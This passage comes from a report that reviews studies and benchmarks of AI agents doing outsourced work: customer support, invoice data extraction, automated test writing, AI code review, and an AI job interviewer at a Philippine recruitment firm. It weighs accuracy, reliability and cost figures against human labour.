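Huang and colleagues summarise the results as a drop from about 58% to 35%, but this compares the consumer company's single-turn score with the business company's multi-turn score. For the consumer company alone, the score fell by nearly half. In 9 of the 20 failed conversations the researchers examined, the agent never obtained all the information it needed.

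Tasks that apply fixed business rules are the closest to a bounded process, and they were the easiest in the single-turn version. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 83% of them for the company selling to businesses and 90% for the one selling to consumers. These scores fell to 54.5% and 40% in conversation. A provider might therefore get better results by collecting the details on a form before the agent starts.

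The tests also included requests that the agents should have refused, such as for another customer's email address or unpublished prices. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% in the single-turn version when explicitly instructed to decline them, but its score on two kinds of customer-facing task fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. The added instructions were less effective in multi-turn conversations.

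These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably score far higher. The confidentiality result is also a reason not to rely on instructions alone. An agent can't reveal another customer's address if the framework gives it only the verified customer's records.

### How field errors add up

Document processing is simpler to test, because each field on an invoice or claim form has a right answer. Suppose an invoice has 20 fields: the supplier, invoice number, date, order number and total, and the item code, quantity and price for each of five line items. If an agent reads each field correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it gets the whole invoice right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

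In a batch of 1,000 invoices, 200 of the 20,000 fields would be wrong, and about 182 invoices would contain at least one error. To get 99% of invoices completely right, the agent would need a field accuracy of 99.95%. Errors that occur together affect fewer invoices. If each bad scan caused errors in four fields, the same 200 errors would affect only 50 invoices.

In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) measured accuracy per field and per document. The table compares GPT-5's results with the share of documents it would get completely right if errors were independent and equally likely in every field.

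| Type of document | Fields | Fields right | Documents right, predicted | Documents right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 73% | 76% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |
| Texts with personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |

The simple calculation works well for the first two types. For personal data, it predicts worse results than the model achieved, probably because errors cluster in difficult texts. The 97.9% may also overstate the model's ability, since most texts probably contain only a few of the 56 fields, which range from street names to credit card numbers, and leaving a field blank is then often correct. Each of the four insurance fields contains several smaller ones, which helps explain the low scores.

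On long documents, systems can also fail by leaving out records. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents totaling 4,869 pages. Both missing and wrong values lower the score. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over fifty, mostly because it left out whole records. On tables with more than a thousand rows, every single-pass model scored below 10%. A reviewer who checks only the returned values will not notice a missing row, but code can often detect one by comparing the row count or sum with the document's own total.

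Results were much better for short documents, such as typical invoices. On supply-chain paperwork and similar records, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 98.2% and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 99.0%. Across all documents, Gemini cost no more than a cent a page and Claude Code cost 16 cents. The best version of LlamaExtract ranked first overall, scoring 95.6% at 8.1 cents a page, but Zhang and colleagues work for the company that makes it, so buyers should treat that ranking with some caution.

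Even the best system, LlamaExtract, usually couldn't mark the exact words on the page that a value came from. It scored 46.4% on this, compared with 84.9% for giving a correct value with the right page. The general-purpose models and coding agents don't mark the source unless a developer adds this feature. When the source isn't marked, reviewers have to search for each value themselves, which slows every check.

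Models can fail completely on very large forms. A different benchmark also named *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026) included a financial form with 369 fields, and none of the models tested produced a valid output for it.

### Sending doubtful items to people

A company can reduce checking by giving each answer a confidence score and having a person check only those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lets fewer errors through but gives people more answers to check.

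A model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two small models to read invoices and advertising order forms and rate their confidence in each field. The models rated a right answer above a wrong one 55–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To keep errors to no more than 10% of the fields it approved without review, the bank could approve at most 7% of all fields this way.

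Asking the model five times and looking for disagreement didn't help much, because the model often repeated the same mistake.

Jin and colleagues' software instead combines several checks. It checks whether the text is legible and whether the value is where that field normally appears on similar documents. It also applies rules, such as that net plus tax must equal the total, and compares the answer with a second model's. With these checks, the bank could approve 49–72% of fields within the same error limit.

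A 10% error limit is very loose for an accounts office. If a tenth of the accepted fields were wrong and errors were independent, an invoice with 20 accepted fields would be entirely correct only 12% of the time. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* shows that better confidence scores save labour, but the 49–72% isn't an estimate of the share of invoices that could skip review.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports a stricter result, in which 62% of answers were accepted and 95% of those were correct. If the pump maker could do the same with 1,000 invoices, 620 would skip review and 31 of those would be wrong. The clerk in the earlier example makes an undetected error on one invoice in 200, so would get about three of the 620 wrong. The saving is worthwhile only if it exceeds the cost of the 28 extra errors.

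Some published figures are too good to accept without checking. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of fields its method would automate, compared with a "base rate" of 73.3%. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same answers, because 99.1% of 80% is about 79% of all fields, which is more than the 73.3% that were correct.

On a benchmark by Goh and Mueller, whose company Cleanlab sells confidence scoring, GPT-5 made at least one mistake in 24–70% of documents, depending on the type. They say their method lets teams handle 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest, but a team that reviewed only 5% of these documents would miss most of the ones with mistakes, however good the confidence scores were.

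*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends setting the threshold on one set of documents, testing it on another and not relaxing it if the results are poor. If no threshold meets the error limit with the reviewers available, people should keep checking everything. The company should also measure how often reviewers change correct values.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

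Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a single success rate leaves out most of what a company needs to know before letting an agent work unattended. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Five attempts at each task |
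| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes and faults? | Reworded requests, changed data formats, failing tools |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rates its own work |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | An AI judge reads the record of each attempt |

The score for consistency of outcomes on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails one attempt in five scores 0.36.

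Consistency is therefore quite separate from accuracy. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the most accurate agent completed 83.1% of attempts and scored 0.77 for outcome consistency. Another completed 78.5% but scored 0.50. An agent that completed 32.1% scored 0.69 because it repeatedly failed many of the same tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, up to mid-2026, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models coped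 well with failing tools but did worse when someone reworded the request.

It is harder to say exactly how far reliability lags behind, because the two scales aren't comparable. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Most agents on the airline tasks already score above 0.9 for robustness, so that part has little room to rise. The study also didn't include the newest models of late 2026.

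The separate measures are more useful for planning a process. On the airline tasks, no agent had higher confidence in a successful attempt than in a failed one more than 75% of the time, and the most accurate agent did so 68% of the time. This agrees with OCBC's finding on documents. An agent that escalates only when its confidence is low will therefore fail to escalate many of its failures.

The airline results come from only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. An agent that acted correctly would fail such a task every time. Old airline scores therefore understate what agents could do and make their failures look more clustered than they were. Sierra has since corrected many tasks.

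### Real customers and untidy records

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, varied less and objected less often when something went wrong. They also tended to rate the agents more favourably than people did.

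Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to nine points, more than many of the gaps between competing agents. The simulated customers least resembled speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company with many such customers has more reason to test with real people.

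A simulator can also spoil a task by revealing information too early, inventing facts or ending the conversation too soon. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the agent may then face a different problem than the designers intended, even if its score doesn't change.

All failures also score zero, whether the agent transfers a customer to a person when it should have solved the problem or refunds the wrong order. The transfer would take the pump maker's Manila team 15 minutes, at a cost of $3, while the wrong refund could cost far more. An agent can also pass without asking the customer to confirm a return, because the software checks the database but not whether the customer agreed.

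The test databases are tidier than a company's records. In τ-bench, each task has one correct outcome, and the database contains the facts needed to reach it. Shi and colleagues generated the bank's documents from a single structured list of products and rules, partly so that the documents wouldn't accidentally conflict. A real support team may have two articles that give different refund periods, and perhaps only an experienced worker knows which is out of date.

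## Studies of automated test writing and code review

Programmers check new software with tests and code reviews because it has no equivalent of the purchase order used to check an invoice. A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In a code review, another programmer reads a proposed change and either asks for corrections or approves it.

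Testing and code review both take up expensive time. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that reviews at Google take thousands of developer-years a year. Testing is also easy to outsource, because a client can write down the steps and the expected result, and the tester doesn't need to have written the software. Demand for testing rises before each release, which is another reason to buy the work instead of hiring for it. Review is harder to specify, but a company that outsources its programming, for instance to an Indian software services firm, can have the same provider review the code.

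### How an agent writes a test

Suppose the pump maker's accounting software accepts an invoice automatically if the price is within 2% of the purchase order. An agent that writes tests reads this rule and the existing tests, then proposes a test in which the software should reject a $1,600 invoice for a $1,000 order. The framework runs the test. If the test crashes, perhaps because the agent didn't create a supplier record, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Once the test passes, the framework checks whether it adds anything to the existing tests and, if so, sends it to a programmer.

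The usual measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The test with the $1,600 invoice might give the price rule full coverage. But if a programmer had mistyped the rule's 2% limit as 20%, the test would still pass, because the invoice is 60% too high and exceeds both limits. A test with a $1,100 invoice, which is 10% too high, would catch the error. Mutation testing checks for such gaps by planting small faults, called mutants, in the program and rerunning the tests. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that fault.

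Planted faults are a better guide than code coverage to how good a set of tests is. Earlier research cited in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) found that coverage isn't strongly related to how many faults the tests catch, after controlling for the number of tests. Tests that catch planted faults tend to catch real ones.

### Tests that lock in a fault

Suppose the software does contain the mistake and accepts differences of up to 20%. An agent that has only the code finds a 20% rule and writes a test to check that the software accepts a $1,100 invoice. The test passes. When somebody later corrects the rule to 2%, the test fails, and a programmer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

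Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three open-source projects and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code without access to the correct version.

| Project | Tests that revealed the fault | Tests that locked it in | Neither |
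|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 2.6% | 16.9% | 80.5% |
| Qiskit | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| pandas | 4.8% | 16.9% | 78.4% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a function crashed when called with its default options. The generated test treated the crash as correct, though anyone who knew what the function was for would have found that odd.

Standard test generators keep only tests that pass, so they would have discarded the few that revealed a fault. Other tests checked for the faulty behavior as if it were correct. When Charoosaei and colleagues replayed each project's later changes, 83–91% of these tests still did so at the end, and the projects' own tests caught the fault at some point in only 6–36% of cases.

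Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably detect more of the faults, but it would still need a process that reports failing tests to somebody instead of discarding them. Giving the model a written description of what the software should do also helps, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that the improvement was limited and that people still had to check the expected results.

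### Meta's test generators

Meta's first system, TestGen-LLM, was designed around this limitation. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes how it extended tests that engineers had written for Instagram and Facebook. It discarded any new test that didn't build (turn into a working program), failed any of five runs or didn't exercise any code that the existing tests missed. It discarded failing tests because it had no way to determine whether the software or the test was wrong. The remaining tests could catch future changes that broke working features, but they couldn't reveal existing faults.

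The team tried the system on 86 test classes, which are files of tests for one component.

| Test classes with at least one new test that… | Share |
|---|---|
| built | 75% |
| built and passed every time | 57% |
| built, passed every time and added coverage | 25% |

The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of individual tests, which makes the model look much more reliable than it was. Only 4–5% of single attempts produced a usable test, or one in every 20 to 25. Software rejected the failures without an engineer having to look at them, and with this kind of automated checking an agent can still cost little to use despite a low success rate.

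Engineers accepted 73% of the tests overall. In the largest trial, at Facebook, they accepted 144 of 280 tests, rejected or abandoned 64 and never reviewed 61. The typical test added little coverage, with a median of 2.5 additional lines of code in the first trial.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's later system, ACH, which uses mutation testing. ACH starts from a description of a problem, such as a past privacy bug, and plants similar faults in other parts of the software. It then writes tests that pass on the original code and fail on the faulty version. From 10,795 components, it produced 571 tests that caught faults no existing test had caught. Nearly half added no coverage, so TestGen-LLM would have discarded them. ACH's tests caught 15% of the planted faults, compared with 2.4% for TestGen-LLM's.

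Engineers again accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they thought only 36% were relevant to privacy. Messenger's engineers accepted 90% and WhatsApp's 56%. Foster and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the two teams' cultures. If so, another company can't assume that its own engineers would accept 73%.

ACH also assumes the existing code is right. A third Meta system looks for tests that pass on the old version of the software and fail on a proposed new one. Such a failure proves the software's behaviour has changed, but the programmer may have intended the change. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model guess the purpose of each change from its code and description, list what could go wrong and write tests for those risks. This produced a suspicious failure for 7.9% of changes, compared with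 4.0% when the model didn't guess the purpose.

AI judges and fixed rules filtered out the failures that looked harmless. For 41 of the remaining failures, the team asked engineers whether they had intended the change. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so at five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours in total. That is very little time for preventing four serious failures, but every case had to go to someone who knew what the change was meant to do.

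### What happens to an AI reviewer's comments

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which other people, and now AI reviewers, can comment on before anyone merges it into the product. The appliance maker Beko introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4 and asked its programmers to label what they did with each comment. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) found that programmers marked 73.8% of the comments as resolved, which at Beko meant they had made the suggested change.

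The average time to close a pull request also rose by 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The trend differed among the three projects studied, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The figures also measure elapsed time, much of which a programmer may spend on other work. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that an AI reviewer gets changes through faster.

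Most studies of newer agents use data from open-source projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025 and checked whether suggested changes reached the final code.

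| Study | What counts as success | AI comments or suggestions | Human suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | Programmer says the change was made | 73.8% | Not given |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | About 71% | Not given |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code is in the merged product | 16.6% | 56.5% |

Differences in definitions probably explain much of the gap between 71% and 16.6%. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a closed discussion doesn't prove that anybody fixed the problem. A client that pays a review provider per resolved comment would have the same difficulty as one that pays for "resolved" support chats.

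Zhong and colleagues' comparison of agents with people is more informative because it applies the same definition to both. People's suggestions were more than three times as likely as agents' to end up in the product. Code also grew longer and more complex after programmers adopted an agent's suggestion than after they adopted a person's. However, agents comment on far more code than people do, and programmers can ignore a bad comment quickly, so a low adoption rate is tolerable if the useful comments catch expensive faults.

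Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that stayed unresolved. The most common explanations were that the agent was wrong or that the programmer had designed the code that way on purpose. Agents can make fewer errors as models improve, but to avoid objecting to deliberate choices, an agent needs information about decisions that may not appear in the code.

Some companies report much better results. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service in which several agents examine each pull request. After the company adopted it, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. However, Anthropic sells the service, and the 1% includes only the false alarms that engineers marked. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs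 $15–25. If an offshore programmer cost $30 an hour, the same money would buy 30 to 50 minutes of their time, so the saving isn't obvious for small changes. A person also still has to decide whether to approve each pull request.

### Faults that AI reviewers miss

Field studies of code review can't count the faults that every reviewer missed, because nobody commented on them. To count them, researchers have to give the reviewer code with known faults.

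*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering.

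| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes. Reviews cost an average of about nine cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku.

Such a reviewer can still be useful. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 19% of the agent-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. If Opus at high effort accepted 45% of those wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones, about one accepted change in ten would be wrong, instead of one in five. That is good value for nine cents, but a client that needs the software to work would need another check.

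The strict standard may be unfair to the reviewers. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour needed to pass the stricter test. The researchers themselves had trouble working out what the software was supposed to do in these cases.

Amazon researchers got worse results with a wider range of models. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents pairs of programs written for the same request, one right and one wrong, and asked them to judge each program separately. The agents were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

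AI reviewers were much better at catching faults in computer chip designs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested twelve current models, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, though some rejected more than half of the correct ones. The choice of faults may explain much of the difference. Cuadron and Gupta used only mistakes that an agent had already made and failed to notice, which are likely to be the hardest for another agent to detect. These mistakes also matter most to a company whose agents write the code.

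### When agents write, test and review the code

When one agent writes code, another tests it and a third reviews it, how much protection the testing and review give depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose 100 changes are faulty, and the tests and the reviewer each miss 20% of them. If the misses are independent, four faulty changes get past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the ones that the tests miss, 20 get past, as many as with no review.

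*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code will tend to miss errors made by another model from the same family, because the two share training data and blind spots. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. In the price example, a reviewer without the 2% limit would find the writer's 20% rule consistent.

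In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), adding a second independent reviewer didn't improve the results on a set of programming problems. The final code passed 75% of the time with two reviewers and 77% with one.

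Even models from different companies tend to fail on the same work. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 programming requests taken from the histories of real projects. On about 16% of the chains, all ten agents failed on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, all ten would be expected to fail on fewer than one chain. Ten agents therefore provide much less protection than ten independent checks, though they didn't necessarily make identical mistakes, since some requests are simply hard.

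The agents also worked through the chains without outside feedback, never learning whether their code had passed the researchers' hidden tests. They handled each request in a new conversation, using the code they had left after the previous one. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains ended with fully working code.

Some of this drop would occur even if mistakes were independent, since a 95% success rate on each request gives a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The agents made no mistakes in 39% of the attempts, and in the other successful attempts they fixed their mistakes before the end. But mistakes also spread, and a request that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. The agents tested their work before submitting it, but this barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

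Later requests succeeded almost as often when they built on verified agent code as when they built on code written by people. The agents lacked a reliable outside check, and even a crude one helped. Telling them only that verification had failed, then allowing one attempt at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. In experiments with two of the models, naming the failing test once worked about as well as three rounds of telling the agent only that its work was wrong.

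A tester who tries the new feature and reports that it doesn't work can help an agent without reading any code. The tester can also make some mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, the share of completed chains fell by at most two percentage points. The tester should check the work before the agent starts the next request, because mistakes that were repaired did no further harm.

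### Who reviews the agents' code

Anthropic reports that its engineers each produce three times as much code as a year earlier and that review has become a bottleneck. Cihan and colleagues cite a study in which Google's programmers spent 3.2 hours a week on reviews. If code output tripled and review time per line stayed the same, they would spend 9.6 hours.

Reviewing each change may also take longer. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Zhong and colleagues found a much smaller increase of 11.8%, but they counted rounds of discussion, not time, when comparing people's reviews of AI-written and human-written code. Heavy users of AI may also submit larger changes.

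Many reviewers seem to have responded by reviewing less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined nearly 34,000 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may have read some of these changes without commenting. A company can't conclude from fewer human comments that agents' code needs little human review, since reviewers may not have had time.

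When people do get involved, they give kinds of feedback that agents mostly don't. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 95% of agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested code improvements. People did this too, but they also asked why the programmer had chosen an approach, requested tests and explained how the project worked. A study summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that people working on agents' pull requests mostly provided guidance, such as the project's conventions and background. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar evidence that people often steer the agent instead of independently checking its code.

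Steering an agent and checking its code are different jobs, because a reviewer who tells the agent how to fix a problem may come to share its assumptions about what the code should do. Both jobs also take extra work, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites programmers who complain that low-quality AI contributions shift this work from the submitter to the reviewer. If a provider uses agents to write code and the client's engineers review it, the provider's labour costs fall and the client's rise, but the provider's invoice will reflect only the fall in its own costs.

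### Dividing up a testing or review contract

The pump maker could let an agent write tests for parts of its accounting software that have worked for years. Such code usually does what it should, so tests that record its current behaviour are useful. An agent can also repair tests that break when a screen changes, plant faults in the code to find tests that miss them, and run a written list of checks. It can look for ordinary defects in a code change before a person reviews it.

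For a new price rule, however, someone at the pump maker has to decide that the limit is 2% and write it down, preferably with a few examples, such as accepting $1,015 and rejecting $1,100 on a $1,000 order. An agent can then turn the rule and examples into tests. Outsourced testers need the same information, and one who has only ever followed the client's script knows no more about the software's purpose than an agent does. Such a tester is easier to replace than one who has worked with the client for years and would question a 20% limit without being told.

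Final approval should stay with someone who knows the purpose of the change and can answer the question Meta asked its engineers. That person can work for the provider, but then the client is paying for knowledge of its business as well as hours of testing.

The contract should also not base payment on the number of tests or comments, or on code coverage, because an agent can produce thousands of tests and comments at almost no cost, and many of them may catch nothing. The client could instead plant faults in a copy of its software and measure how many the provider finds, how many false alarms it raises and how long the client's own engineers spend dealing with them. The same trial would work for an agent and for the human testers it might replace. Some of the planted faults should be code that runs correctly but applies the wrong business rule.

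## Field experiments inside outsourcing firms

Researchers can test an agent in a working business by randomly assigning some of the company's real cases to the agent and the rest to people. The agent can then get easier cases only by chance. One outsourcing company let researchers do this with tens of thousands of job interviews.

### An AI interviewer at a recruitment firm

Companies outsource their hiring to PSG Global Solutions, which belongs to Teleperformance, one of the largest BPO providers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications that PSG received between March and June 2025 for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The jobs paid about $280–435 a month and served 43 large clients, mostly American and European companies.

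A PSG recruiter normally interviews the applicant for 10 to 20 minutes, following a guide with up to 14 topics. The applicant then takes a language and reasoning test, and the recruiter decides whether to make an offer. In the experiment, 40,103 eligible applicants got an AI interviewer, 13,557 got a human one and 13,396 could choose between the two. The AI spoke to applicants by phone, used the same guide and told them at the start that it was an AI. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and made the hiring decision.

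| Share of applicants who… | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The AI interviews led to about ten more job starts per 1,000 applicants. Of the PSG recruiters surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse.

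Retention rose only because more people started work. About 82% of those who started stayed for a month, whether an AI or a human had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

The experiment closely tests the claim that agents can take over outsourced work. It took place inside a real outsourcing firm, the alternative was labour at Philippine wages, and the AI conducted the interview instead of assisting a recruiter. But the AI replaced only one bounded step. PSG had already written down what to ask, and recruiters still judged the answers, so the results don't show what would have happened if the AI had also chosen whom to hire.

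### Why the AI's interviews led to more hires

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to the AI collecting more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters were more likely to stop early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement.

Recruiters may also have been more lenient when they hadn't conducted the interview themselves. They gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores, although the applicants did no better on the tests. But among people who accepted an offer, 73% of those interviewed by the AI started work, compared with 69% of those interviewed by a human, and leniency alone wouldn't explain that difference. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

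Of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI, probably in part because it could interview them immediately. They had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, so a company that offers the choice can't compare the two groups as if they were equally qualified.

The AI had technical failures in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with it. The overall results include these cases. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist, which is a reason for some caution. However, the researchers had registered the study in advance, so they had less freedom to pick favourable results.

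### What the interviews cost

Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the AI cut the median wait for an interview from 0.51 to 0.32 days. But the median time from interview to decision rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. Getting from application to first day at work took 22 days instead of 19.

Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview in the Philippines at $2.48, after reducing the firm's estimate by a third to avoid overstating the savings. They give three possible prices for an AI interview, based on a comparable vendor's public rates, and assume a set-up cost of $10,000.

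| Price of an AI interview | Saving per interview | Interviews needed to recover set-up cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $1.18 | 8,475 |
| $2.06 | $0.42 | 23,810 |
| $3.03 | None | Never |

If a person had to repeat the 12% of interviews that failed or that applicants refused, the saving at the lowest price would fall to $0.88. At the middle price, it would fall to $0.12, and PSG would need more than 80,000 interviews to recover the set-up cost.

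The estimates also leave out the extra work recruiters do when they review an interview they didn't conduct. If this extra work cost about half as much as conducting the interview, even the $1.18 saving would disappear. The paper reports how long applicants waited for a decision but not how many minutes recruiters spent on each review, so it doesn't show that the AI reduced labour costs.

In the paper's high-wage example, where a human interview costs $6.37, the AI saves money at all three prices and recovers the set-up cost within 3,000 interviews. In the Philippines, the extra hires may be worth more to PSG than the cheaper interviews. Even at the lowest AI price, using AI for 40,103 interviews would save only about $37,000 after set-up, while the AI group had roughly 400 more job starts than human interviews would have produced.

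### Support staff with an AI assistant

A company can also leave the conversation to its workers and use AI to suggest what to write. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people who provided technical support by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and some worked for outsourcing firms. The AI assistant used an early GPT model to suggest replies and find relevant documents. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions.

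The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It had only two trainers and a limited number of licences, so members of the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how output changed for workers who had just received the assistant and for those who hadn't.

Only a small pilot in this study was randomised. Otherwise, managers decided who got the assistant first, and the workers who received it were already more productive. They resolved 2.0 issues an hour before they got it and 2.5 afterwards, while workers who never got it resolved 1.7. The researchers estimated a gain of 15% after accounting for differences between workers, their experience and the time of year. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 without those adjustments would give a gain of 47%.

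Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also suggests that an assistant can disrupt top performers' work. Industry estimates put annual turnover in contact centres at up to 60%, so a provider always has many new workers who could benefit.

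A 15% rise in output means that the same work takes 13% fewer hours. In the earlier example of 1,000 support cases, this would cut the cost of the Manila team from $2,000 to about $1,740. If the workers who handle Fin's escalated cases and callbacks were also 15% faster, Fin and those workers together would cost about $1,800. That is 4% more than the Manila team alone, instead of 3% less. These figures exclude the cost of the assistant.

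That calculation assumes that an assistant from 2020 is as useful today and that its benefits carry over from long technical chats to simpler cases. Modern assistants should be better, but so are the agents that would replace the workers. The study supports the claim that fewer people can handle the same volume, but it has no data on wages or total employment, so it doesn't show whether the company employed fewer people.

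### Agents that answer customers themselves

In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that replied to customers directly. The experiment ran for 17 days in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, whose support workers are freelancers paid per chat. The researchers randomly chose 302 workers to supervise the agent on suitable chats while handling other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

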